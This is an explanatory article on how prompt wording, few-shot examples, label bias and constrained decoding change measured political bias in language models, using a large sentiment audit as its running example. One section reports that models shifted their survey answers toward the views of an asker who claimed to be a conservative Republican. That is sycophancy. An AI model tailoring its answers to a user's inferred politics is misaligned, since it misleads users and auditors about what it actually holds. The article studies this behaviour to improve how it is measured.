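# How Prompt Format Changes Measured Political Bias in Language Models

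## What a political bias audit measures and where the prompt enters

A political bias audit tests whether a language model treats political people, parties or positions differently. An auditor sends the model many prompts, scores the replies and compares the scores across political groups. The result, called the measured bias, may be a gap in average sentiment between left-wing and right-wing politicians, or a position on a chart of political views. It combines the model's tendencies with effects of how the auditor asked, many of which come from the prompt.

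Such audits matter partly because researchers now use language models to measure political text. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score how the news site Nation.Cymru writes about political parties, on a five-point scale from −1 to +1. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) used a model to list the politicians mentioned in each speech and rate the speaker's sentiment toward them. If a model labels a sentence more harshly just because it names a right-wing politician, that error carries over into the findings about the news site or the parliament.

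### From a list of items to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token (the decoding step), appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply ends. After initial training on large amounts of text, a model can only continue a document, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable answers. This stage, called instruction tuning, produces the kind of model that the public uses and that most audits test. The model computes next-token probabilities from every word of the prompt, including words that have nothing to do with politics.

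An audit begins with the choice of items, which are the sentences, statements or topics the model must respond to. Items work best in matched sets that differ only in their political element, because few other things could then cause a difference in the replies. For *BIPOLAR*, an audit about the war between Russia and Ukraine, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) wrote two versions of every event, one with each country as the actor.

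The auditor then puts each item in a prompt. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used prompts with up to four parts: an opening question, the statement, a list of answer options, and an instruction pressing the model to choose one. Only the question and the statement appeared in every prompt. An auditor may also add solved examples, each showing an input and its correct answer. This makes a few-shot prompt, while a prompt with only instructions is zero-shot. Filip and colleagues used zero-shot prompts that asked for a sentiment score from 0 to 100 with no justification.

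The next step is decoding, which selects the tokens that make up the reply. Greedy decoding, or a temperature of zero, always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give different replies on different runs. An auditor can also use the probabilities directly, without a written reply. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) computed an expected score from the probabilities of the four permitted answers.

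Researchers still have to turn a written reply into a label. This is trivial if the reply is the single word "negative", but a paragraph must be classified by a person, a string-matching program or another model. Replies that fit no label, such as a refusal or an answer that argues both sides, are invalid responses. Filip and colleagues repeated a query several times when the reply was malformed and excluded any replies that remained unusable.

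Finally, the auditor turns the labels into numbers, averages them by political group and compares the averages. A common coding is −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and +1 for positive. In the Russia–Ukraine audit, the measured bias for a category of events was the mean score toward Ukraine minus the mean score toward Russia. Across all events, the five models scored Ukraine higher, though by very different margins.

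Some tasks have right answers, and there the auditor can check the model's accuracy as well as its even-handedness. Human annotators read each sentence and agree on a label, the gold label. The usual measure of agreement with gold labels is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the model's "negative" labels are correct) with recall (how many of the truly negative sentences the model labelled negative):

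F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 150 sentences are negative, and a model labels 120 sentences negative, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/150 = 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67. With three labels, auditors often compute F1 for each label and take the mean. A model with a high F1 score can still be biased. Two models may make the same number of mistakes, but one may make them evenly across all politicians and the other mostly on right-wing politicians.

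### Three kinds of task

Most audits use one of three tasks: sentiment toward named politicians, a political questionnaire, or open-ended writing. These tasks measure different things, so two audits can get conflicting results without either being wrong.

In target-oriented sentiment classification, the model judges whether a sentence is negative, neutral or positive toward one person or thing named in it. The target matters because a sentence can contain harsh words aimed at something else. The Nation.Cymru study gives the example "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", where Plaid, a Welsh party, is criticising the policy and is not itself being criticised. Auditors use this task to test whether a person's identity changes how the model classifies an otherwise identical text. The task does not directly show which policies the model would endorse.

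The best-known political questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a public website with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". They cover views on one's country and the world (7), the economy (14), personal social values (18), wider society (12), religion (5) and sex (6). The respondent chooses among "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

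The exact weights are proprietary, so researchers have had to reconstruct them. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitted a linear model to the coordinates it returned. The fitted model predicted the coordinates of 50 held-out sets to within a few thousandths of a point. In their reconstruction, 18 propositions count toward the economic axis, 43 toward the social axis and one toward neither. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly different version, with 17 economic and 45 social propositions. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average but the social coordinate by only 0.47, so a single unstable answer affects the economic score more.

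Two properties of the test make its results harder to interpret. First, a model that guesses at random lands, on average, at the centre of the chart, so a score near zero may come from moderate answers or from answers unrelated to the questions. Second, agreement is more often the right-wing answer, which pushes a respondent that tends to agree toward the right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the propositions by hand and counted 36 where agreement is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which drew on 88,110 model responses, concluded that the test exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. Röttger and colleagues also object that people rarely put survey questions to a chatbot.

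Open-ended writing is closer to ordinary use. The model writes a headline, an essay or an answer, and the auditor looks for differences in tone, emphasis and omission. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) had models write news headlines for and against a topic, then used a separate classifier to identify the sentiment toward each person or institution in the Urdu headlines. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used a judge model to compare a model's treatment of a left-coded topic with its treatment of a paired right-coded one. The judge scores each pair from 0 (symmetric) to 2 (clearly asymmetric) and gives the direction of any asymmetry. The weakness of both methods is that the classifier or judge may have a political bias of its own, which the auditor cannot easily separate from the bias of the model under test.

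### A sentiment audit in full

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) is one of the largest audits of this sort and serves as the running example from here on. The audit is based on the idea that when a sentence says a politician "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", a reliable classifier should return the same label whichever politician is named.

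The sentences came from MAD-TSC, a collection of European news sentences with gold labels. The researchers chose 450 of them, 150 for each of the three labels, and discarded those that a new name would make false or ungrammatical. For example, they discarded a sentence about "IMF director Christine Lagarde" because nobody else on the list fits the title. They wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence and produced all of them in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The filter was sensible but imperfect. One sentence that passed describes a politician damaging the European Union's reputation by meeting a dictator, which suits some names on a worldwide list better than others.

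The list held 1,319 politicians, chosen from those mentioned most in the news. The researchers sorted them by party into eight groups: far left, left, centre-left, centre, centre-right, right, far right, and "big tent" for parties that span the spectrum. They balanced the list across countries and groups but could not balance it by gender. Men made up 75 percent of the list and about 90 percent of the far-right group.

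The researchers inserted every name into every sentence, which gives 450 × 1,319 = 593,550 prompts for one model in one language. They tested seven models: GPT-4o-mini, Aya-Expanse-32B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and two sizes of Qwen (7B and 72B). The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. Testing each model in six languages made 42 combinations and produced nearly 25 million replies. Each prompt contained nine solved examples and an instruction to answer with one word: negative, neutral or positive. The researchers chose this format after a small pilot and set the temperature to zero.

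To measure how much the names alone change the labels, Elbouanani and colleagues defined an inconsistency score. For each sentence they collected the labels that it received across all names and computed the entropy of that collection, a standard measure of how mixed a set is. They then averaged over the sentences:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ  and  IC = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ) / m

Here pₖ is the share of names that received label k, and m is the number of sentences. If, for example, 900 of 1,000 names draw "neutral" in one sentence and 100 draw "negative", then with base-2 logarithms the neutral replies contribute 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the negative ones 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, for an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If a second sentence draws "positive" for all 1,000 names, its entropy is 0, and the inconsistency score over the two sentences is about 0.23. The highest possible value, for an even three-way split,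 is 1.58 bits. Elbouanani and colleagues do not state which base they used. With natural logarithms the 0.47 would be 0.33, so comparing scores between audits requires checking the base.

A model that labels everything neutral gets a perfect inconsistency score of zero, which is why the researchers plotted inconsistency against accuracy. Entropy also doesn't show which politicians get the negative labels, so you need the average label for each group to distinguish political bias from instability. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 politicians in the example belong to the far right. If all 100 negative labels fall on them, their average is −0.5 and everyone else's is 0. If the negative labels are spread evenly across the list, every group averages −0.1 and there is no political gap. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases.

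In those averages, politicians of the left, centre-left and centre received more positive labels than the overall mean, and politicians of the right and far right received more negative ones. Among individuals, the Italian anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone (+0.14) and John F. Kennedy (+0.13) scored near the top, while Donald Trump (−0.23), Marine Le Pen (−0.28), Joseph Stalin (−0.34) and Adolf Hitler (−0.81) scored far below. Hitler's low score is an error even though a low opinion of him is well founded, because the task was to label the sentence, and the model's associations with his name overrode the words around it. Using invented names removed most of the differences between groups, which supports this explanation.

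The gaps were wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, although Aya-Expanse-32B, a model built for multilingual use, had pronounced gaps in the non-Western languages too. Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B produced larger gaps than smaller models in the same families, and the labels from Qwen-72B agreed more closely across languages than those from Qwen-7B. Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar effect of size with a different task, the Political Compass Test, and mostly newer models. In their results, larger models scored further toward the libertarian left. Because two different tasks showed similar patterns, the effect of size is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

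The pattern has exceptions. The researchers compared the groups in pairs with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another, and counted differences as significant at p < 0.01. They found no significant gap between left and far-right politicians for Mistral-7B in Chinese or Arabic, or for Qwen-7B in Arabic. "All models in all languages" is therefore true of inconsistency, which appeared in all 42 combinations, but not of the left–right gap.

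The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six still leaned left under the default prompt. The exact numbers from the older models are less likely to hold for newer ones than the direction of the lean.

### A gap under one prompt and a gap that survives

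With twenty-five million replies, chance has little effect on the results, but every reply came from one prompt format, translated into six languages. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what that prompt produces, not of what another prompt would have produced. The auditor therefore has to distinguish two claims that look alike in print: that groups differed under the prompt used, and that they still differ when the prompt changes.

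Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the Political Compass Test with ten versions of the opening question, all with the same meaning. Asking how the model "perceives" each proposition placed it at −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. Asking it to state its opinion placed it at −3.2 and −4.4. All ten wordings placed the model in the libertarian left, but its coordinates changed, so a different verb could have changed a ranking of models by their coordinates.

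Other changes can reverse even the direction of the measured bias. Törnberg and Schimmel took 500 survey questions that divide American Democrats from Republicans and placed one sentence before each, in which the asker claims to be a conservative Republican, leaving the questions and options unchanged. Without the sentence, the six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of the items; with it, they did so on 14 to 43 percent. The added sentence is more than a rewording, since it gives the model new information about its user, so anyone claiming robustness has to specify which changes the claim covers.

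In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on thousands of real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The models voted most like left and centre-left parties. When the researchers reworded the voting instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, smaller models changed some individual votes, but the overall pattern held. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the party named as each motion's author, and several models supported motions less often when that party was right-wing. They did not test whether this effect also holds when the instruction is reworded, so the evidence that it is robust is weaker than for the overall voting pattern.

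A comparison between groups requires the gap between their average scores to stay the same when the prompt changes. Suppose left-wing politicians average +0.05 under one prompt and far-right politicians −0.15, a gap of 0.20. A harsher prompt that lowers both averages by 0.10 leaves the gap unchanged. A prompt that draws more neutral labels may pull both averages toward zero and shrink the gap to 0.05, even though the model is the same.

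## Choosing between zero-shot and few-shot prompts

An auditor decides early whether to include solved examples in a prompt. Examples often help a model, especially a small one, return accurate labels in a usable form. They also give the model information about the expected answers, and in a political audit that information can be political.

### What solved examples do

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the sentence that the model must classify. In what researchers call in-context learning, these examples change the model's next-token probabilities but not its parameters.

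Adding examples to a prompt most visibly changes the format of the answers. After nine examples that each end in a single word, a model will most likely end the tenth with a single word too. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 0.53 without examples and 0.86 with one. A single article can't show how to separate four topics, so most of the gain probably came from seeing how to answer.

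Examples also suggest how common each label is. If six of nine examples are negative, the model may choose "negative" more often for sentences that are hard to classify. This would help if two-thirds of the test sentences were negative, but it causes errors in an audit with equal numbers of each label.

Examples can also show where to draw the line between labels. One of the nine examples in Elbouanani and colleagues' prompt quotes the target, Bocheński, praising someone else's bravery. The example is labeled neutral, which shows that praise for another person does not count toward the target's label.

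It is unclear how much models learn from such details. Dwivedi and Soni cite earlier work by Min and colleagues, who found that using random labels in the examples hardly reduced accuracy on several tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that when strong recent models solved reasoning problems, examples mainly helped them match the expected output format, and prompts without examples usually did as well or better. An auditor therefore should not assume that a few well-chosen examples have taught the model the annotators' standard.

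### Label bias

Label bias is a tendency to choose some labels more than others regardless of the input. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, described three forms of it in GPT-3, an early large language model:

- Majority label bias favours the label that appears most often in the examples.
- Recency bias favours the labels of the last examples.
- Common token bias favours words that were frequent in the training text.

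In one experiment, the prompt for the smallest GPT-3 model tested contained four examples of sentiment classification. Reordering them could change the model's accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model labelled nearly 90 percent of the test sentences negative, so the last example's label influenced it more than the more common label did. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

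Zhao and colleagues also proposed a simple check, replacing the test sentence with "N/A". With two labels, an unbiased model should give each a probability of 50 percent, but under one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8 percent. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". If a real sentence gets 0.55 for positive and 0.45 for negative, dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.89 and 1.18, so the corrected label is negative. The correction requires access to the probabilities, and the auditor has to recalculate it whenever the examples or their order change.

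Label bias does not come only from unbalanced examples. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured it in ten models on 279 tasks, with and without examples. One of their measures compares accuracy across labels:

RSD = (standard deviation of the accuracy for each label) / (overall accuracy)

A model that gets 90 percent of negative sentences right, 60 percent of neutral ones and 30 percent of positive ones has an RSD of about 0.41 if the labels are equally common. For the Llama 2 models, the average RSD was 0.6 or more with zero or two examples. It fell to about 0.4 with eight, and further examples helped little. Corrections like the one above reduced the bias in some settings and increased it in others. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) identified another source of label bias, the number of tokens in the label. This could affect a multilingual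 audit, because a label that is one token in English may be several in Arabic.

These biases persist in newer models, though not uniformly. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They kept the answers fixed and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt. With three "yes" examples and one "no", the judge accepted 86 percent of the answers in one dataset, while human annotators accepted 56.5 percent. In a second dataset, the figures were 83 and 63.5 percent. With one "yes" and three "no", the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the human rate in both datasets.

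Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to answer "yes", so extra "yes" examples strengthened that tendency while extra "no" examples only offset it. The size of the effect is uncertain because they tested only one set with a "yes" majority, and that set also had a different mix of question types from the others. Even so, an auditor should not expect equal imbalances toward different labels to have the same effect. Measured accuracy also depended on which examples were chosen. With a single example in the prompt, it ranged from 53 to 71 percent on the first dataset across five random draws.

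*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) found that diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, can give the same label to every input even when the examples are balanced. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the position of information in a prompt matters most for models under 32 billion parameters and for languages other than English, and hardly at all for models that reason at length before they answer. Reasoning may therefore reduce some order effects, but the paper studied position in general, so it does not prove that the order of examples is harmless for reasoning models.

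Label bias can change the measured gap between groups even when it affects every politician in an audit equally. Suppose a model chooses between "negative" and "neutral", and for one sentence gives "negative" a probability of 0.52 with a far-right name and 0.46 with a left-wing name. The far-right politician gets "negative" and the left-wing politician gets "neutral". If another set of examples adds 0.10 to both probabilities, both politicians get "negative" and the difference disappears. For a sentence that starts at 0.42 and 0.36, the same change creates a difference. The effect on the overall gap depends on how many sentences have probabilities near 0.5, so the auditor has to try more than one set of examples to measure it.

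### The pilot behind the sentiment audit

Before their main audit, Elbouanani and colleagues compared prompts with zero, six and nine examples. They tested four models in English, French and Arabic on the 450 sentences, with the original names still in place. The table gives the F1 scores, with the average of the four models in the last column.

| Examples | Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 70B | Average |
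|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | French | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0 | English | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0 | Arabic | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 6 | French | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 6 | English | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 6 | Arabic | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 9 | French | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 9 | English | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
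| 9 | Arabic | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Averaged over all models and languages, F1 was about 0.57 with no examples, 0.60 with six and 0.66 with nine. The researchers chose the nine-example prompt because it performed best overall, especially in Arabic, the language with the lowest scores.

Examples helped some models much more than others, which the averages don't show. Going from zero to nine examples raised Llama 3 8B's average score across the three languages from 0.44 to 0.63, but raised Llama 3 70B's only from 0.70 to 0.73. The larger model already did well without examples and had less to gain.

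More examples did not always help. Mistral's score in Arabic fell from 0.38 to 0.24 with six examples, then rose to 0.53 with nine. With six examples, half of the 12 combinations of model and language scored lower than with none. Llama 3 8B in English scored higher with six examples (0.66) than with nine (0.59). Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since a score near 0.65 on 450 sentences has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Chance could explain Llama 3 70B's fall from 0.74 to 0.73 in English, but not Mistral's fall in Arabic.

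Newer models show a similar split by size. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2 by 1 to 3 percent, but often improved the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10 percent. GPT-5.2 gained more, nearly 4 percent, on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. Political sentiment is also subjective, so examples might help even a strong model somewhat.

Examples can also make a capable model worse. In Dwivedi and Soni's news-topic experiment, Llama 3.3 70B fell from an F1 of 0.91 without examples to 0.64 with two, and recovered only to 0.78 with eight. Llama 4 Scout also did best without examples, while the changes for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite were not statistically significant. One possible cause is that fewer than four examples cannot cover four topics, so some labels have an example and others appear only in the instructions. This would not explain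 the results with eight examples, which could include two for each topic.

The most direct evidence on political text comes from *Read Between the Lines* (2025), which had models classify the political bias of Bangla news articles. Few-shot prompts gave F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.67, compared with 0.68 to 0.73 for zero-shot prompts, and made models choose "Neutral" too often. In a sentiment audit, extra neutral labels tend to shrink the measured gap, so few-shot prompts could make a model look fairer by making it less accurate.

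The pilot table shows accuracy but not measured bias. Elbouanani and colleagues report that the overall pattern of bias stayed similar with numeric labels and constrained decoding, but they don't report whether it changed with the number of examples, so the left–right gap may have been larger, smaller or the same without examples.

A less accurate prompt can also hide a real gap between groups, because random errors pull the groups' averages toward each other. This complicates the finding that larger models had larger gaps. Even with nine examples, Llama 3 70B was more accurate than Llama 3 8B, so part of the difference in their gaps could come from the larger model's more accurate labels. In a zero-shot audit, the difference in accuracy would have been greater.

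Examples also add to the cost. The nine example sentences total about 240 words in English, so adding them to 593,550 prompts gives each model about 140 million extra words of input. The researchers said the cost of the full experiments, particularly with few-shot prompts, limited how many models and languages they could test.

### The nine examples

The audit uses nine examples, three for each label, in randomised order. This addresses majority label bias and recency bias, but not the political content of the examples, since several of the targets are real politicians.

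| Label | Targets |
|---|---|
| Positive | Focak, Grace Kelly, Angela Merkel |
| Neutral | Bocheński, Sterne, Mariano Rajoy |
| Negative | Marine Le Pen, Angela Merkel, Angela Merkel |

Merkel, the former German chancellor, is labelled positive once and negative twice. Rajoy, a former Spanish prime minister, is labelled neutral, and Le Pen, of France's far-right National Rally, is labelled negative. All three belong to parties on the right or centre-right, and the targets include no well-known left-wing politician. The labels are balanced across the whole set, but with the usual numerical coding, the five examples about these three politicians average −0.4 and the other four average +0.5.

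The Le Pen example is the most problematic. The sentence describes two candidates trying to win over protest voters, including the many who had backed Le Pen's ideas. It contains little explicit criticism of her, so a model could learn from it to associate her name, or her place on the far right, with the answer "negative". The audit is meant to detect this association.

The examples could therefore have primed the model, making negative labels more likely for Le Pen and for politicians like her. This is an inference from the content of the examples, which the researchers did not test. Priming is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Donald Trump and the British far-right politician Nick Griffin (−0.36) also scored low without appearing in the examples. Using invented names removed most of the gap, but that does not show whether the examples primed the model. An invented name has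 no known party, so a model that had learned to link right-wing politicians with negative labels could not apply that link to it.

The test is cheap. An auditor could take 100 of the sentences and 20 politicians from each of the eight political groups, and run them with three versions of the examples:

- the original examples
- the same examples with invented names
- the same examples with left-wing politicians in place of the right-leaning ones

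This comparison takes 48,000 prompts, about 8 percent of a full run for one model in one language. If the left–right gap is the same in all three versions, the names in the examples had little effect. If it shrinks with invented names and shrinks further with left-wing names, the examples contributed to it. The swapped names have to fit their sentences, since a false statement about a well-known person could affect the replies in other ways.

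If an auditor randomises the order of the examples for every prompt, the same sentence may be tested with different orders for different politicians. Some labels could then differ because of the order, which would raise the inconsistency score even for a model that ignores names. The auditor can avoid this by using the same order for every politician within a sentence and changing it between sentences.

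### Using real people's answers as examples

Political examples may be acceptable if the auditor samples them systematically. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) used the answers that 192 of the 200 people elected to the lower house of the Swiss parliament in 2023 had given to Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. For each politician, the researchers gave the model 60 questions and the politician's yes-or-no answers as an earlier conversation. They then asked it one of seven target questions, such as whether everyone benefits from a free market in the long term.

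One politician's answers could push the model to the left or the right. The researchers averaged over all 192 so that the examples as a whole would reflect the views of the parliament. They defined bias as the difference between the average prediction and the politicians' real answers:

pᵢ = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Bias = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n − (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the model's probability of "yes" after seeing politician i's answers, and Aᵢ is 1 if that politician answered "yes" and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of three politicians answered "yes" and the model's probabilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The average prediction is 0.57 and the true share is 0.67. The bias is therefore −0.10, which means the model underestimates agreement by 10 percentage points.

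To test stability, Haller and colleagues wrote 50 paraphrases of each target question and calculated the standard deviation of the bias across them. They compared three prompts: one without examples, one with the 60 questions and random answers, and one with the politicians' real answers. The table gives the standard deviations for instruction-tuned models in percentage points, averaged over the seven questions. Lower values mean more stable results.

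| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Adding examples to the prompt made every model more stable on average. For the smaller models and GPT-3.5, examples with random answers worked about as well as examples with real ones, which suggests that the examples helped mainly by showing the answer format. Real answers clearly improved stability further only for the two larger Llama models.

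Some questions do not follow the average pattern. On whether punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them into society, the standard deviation for Llama 3.1 405B was 1.0 without examples and 4.6 with real answers. The 8B and 70B versions and GPT-3.5 were also more stable without examples on this question. But on the free-market question, real answers reduced the 405B model's standard deviation from 44.0 to 5.3.

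A stable result is not necessarily meaningful. The version of OLMo without instruction tuning answered "no" in all 1,222 cases. Its standard deviation with real answers was only 1.9, but its average prediction was about 51 points from the politicians' answers. The model had a strong label bias, which the formula alone cannot distinguish from a political view.

The content of the examples also affected the measured bias. For Llama 3.1 405B on the free-market question, replacing real answers with random ones reversed the sign of the bias. When Haller and colleagues reordered or removed examples, the last example had a strong influence (a recency effect), even in a prompt with 60 examples.

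This method also measures how well a model predicts the views of particular people, while a zero-shot questionnaire records the model's answers when it has no information about anyone. Only GPT-3.5 showed a mostly liberal bias under this method. The researchers acknowledge that a model may still be biased without such context even if it predicts other people's answers well, so their result does not contradict audits that found a left-wing lean under a default prompt.

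### Political examples and format examples

A fixed set of political examples is riskier than a representative sample, because nothing balances its influence. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tested this influence with 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Before each question, they placed example questions with either left-wing or right-wing answers on topics such as gun control, immigration and abortion. They wrote each example question in two opposing forms, so that a left-wing answer could be either "yes" or "no".

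The difference between the left-wing and right-wing conditions grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine. For most models, examples had more effect than a direct instruction to take a left-wing or right-wing position. Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted on both economic and personal freedom, while the other models shifted mainly on economic freedom.

Some of these shifts were not changes of political position. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models moved in the opposite direction to the one expected, and only the Gemma and GPT-5 models moved as expected. The researchers suggest that similar questionnaires may have appeared in the models' training data. The pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that the examples changed how often a model answered "yes" regardless of what "yes" meant. An auditor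 who uses political examples should therefore include questions worded in both directions, because otherwise a change in the rate of "yes" answers may be mistaken for a change of ideology.

In a final experiment with nine examples, the researchers mixed original and reversed questions in six languages. The GPT-5 models still shifted clearly in every language, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. Political examples that barely affect one model may therefore distort another's results.

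Examples that only show the answer format need not be political. In the experiments that put the political instruction elsewhere in the prompt, Bianchi and colleagues used four unrelated questions, such as whether people should remove their shoes when entering a home, with random yes-or-no answers. These examples don't show the model which political answers to give, but the researchers did not compare this prompt with one that had no examples, so the examples' effect on measured bias is unknown.

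### When each choice is defensible

A zero-shot prompt is the better default for a questionnaire about the model's own answers, because any political example gives the model a position to follow. It also suits open-ended writing and audits of how a model behaves for users who give no examples. It mainly requires that the model follow the instructions without examples. If a small model doesn't, a few non-political examples of the answer format are a reasonable compromise.

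A few-shot prompt is easier to defend for sentiment classification, where auditors can check against gold labels whether the examples help. It also suits small models and languages in which zero-shot accuracy is poor. If the system under audit will use examples in practice, a few-shot prompt is the right choice, and the auditor should test those same examples. The pilot results give a good reason to use few-shot prompts with Llama 3 8B but only a weak one with Llama 3 70B.

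A few-shot prompt for a political audit should have equal numbers of examples for each label and no real politicians among the targets. An alternative is to include real politicians and balance the labels within each political group, but this needs more examples and leaves more room for error. The examples should be the same for every politician audited, and the auditor should repeat at least part of the audit with other examples and other orders. The block of examples should stay in the same place in the prompt. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) found across ten models that moving the block changed predictions and accuracy, and that placing it at the start gave the most stable results.

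Comparing models is harder, since the best prompt for one may be poor for another. Using the same prompt for all can put some models at a disadvantage, but using a different prompt for each makes it unclear whether the model or the prompt caused a difference. The safest approach is to run every model with and without examples on the same subset of test questions. If the ranking changes between the two, the auditor should report both rankings.

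## Restricting the answer to fixed labels

Fixed-label answers save the auditor from having to classify free text. Researchers get them by telling the model to reply with a label, by blocking every other reply, or by reading the labels' probabilities without letting the model write anything. Papers call all three methods "constrained", though each can affect the measured bias differently. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to language models, groups the first two methods as "restricted generation" and treats token-probability methods separately. When a paper describes its answers as "constrained", an auditor therefore has to check which method the researchers used.

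### One prompt under three restrictions

Elbouanani and colleagues use a sentiment prompt that can illustrate all three. They ask for the sentiment toward the target, list the labels "negative", "neutral" and "positive", and require one of those words and "nothing else". They then give the sentence and the target's name. For example, the sentence could be the one about a politician who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict".

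With the instruction alone, the model can still produce any token. It will usually reply "positive", but it may write "The sentiment is positive" or decline to judge. The auditor needs a rule for matching such replies to labels, and some will still be invalid.

Constrained decoding uses the same prompt but adds software that identifies, before each token is generated, which tokens could still lead to one of the three labels. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking) and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Every completed reply is then a valid label, even when the model would otherwise have refused.

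Token-probability scoring uses the same prompt, but the model generates no text. The auditor runs the model once on the prompt and reads the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" as the next token. The auditor can then take the most probable label or use the three probabilities to compute an average score.

This last method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, could get them for open models and, through OpenAI's interface, for the 20 most likely tokens of GPT-4o, but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that when an answer has several tokens, interfaces that return probabilities do so only along the sequence the model selected, so the auditor can't see how probable the other labels were.

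### What masking does to the probabilities

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.06, "neutral" 0.03 and "positive" 0.01, and gives all other text 0.90. Masking removes the 0.90 and divides each label's probability by what is left:

α = 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10

P(label after masking) = P(label) / α

The labels now have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. "Negative" looks like a fairly confident answer, but the calculation uses only a tenth of the model's original probability. A model that had given the labels these probabilities from the start would produce exactly the same output.

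Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the feasible mass. They measure the distortion at each token as log(1/α), which is zero when all the probability is already on allowed tokens. In this example, the distortion is 2.3 using natural logarithms.

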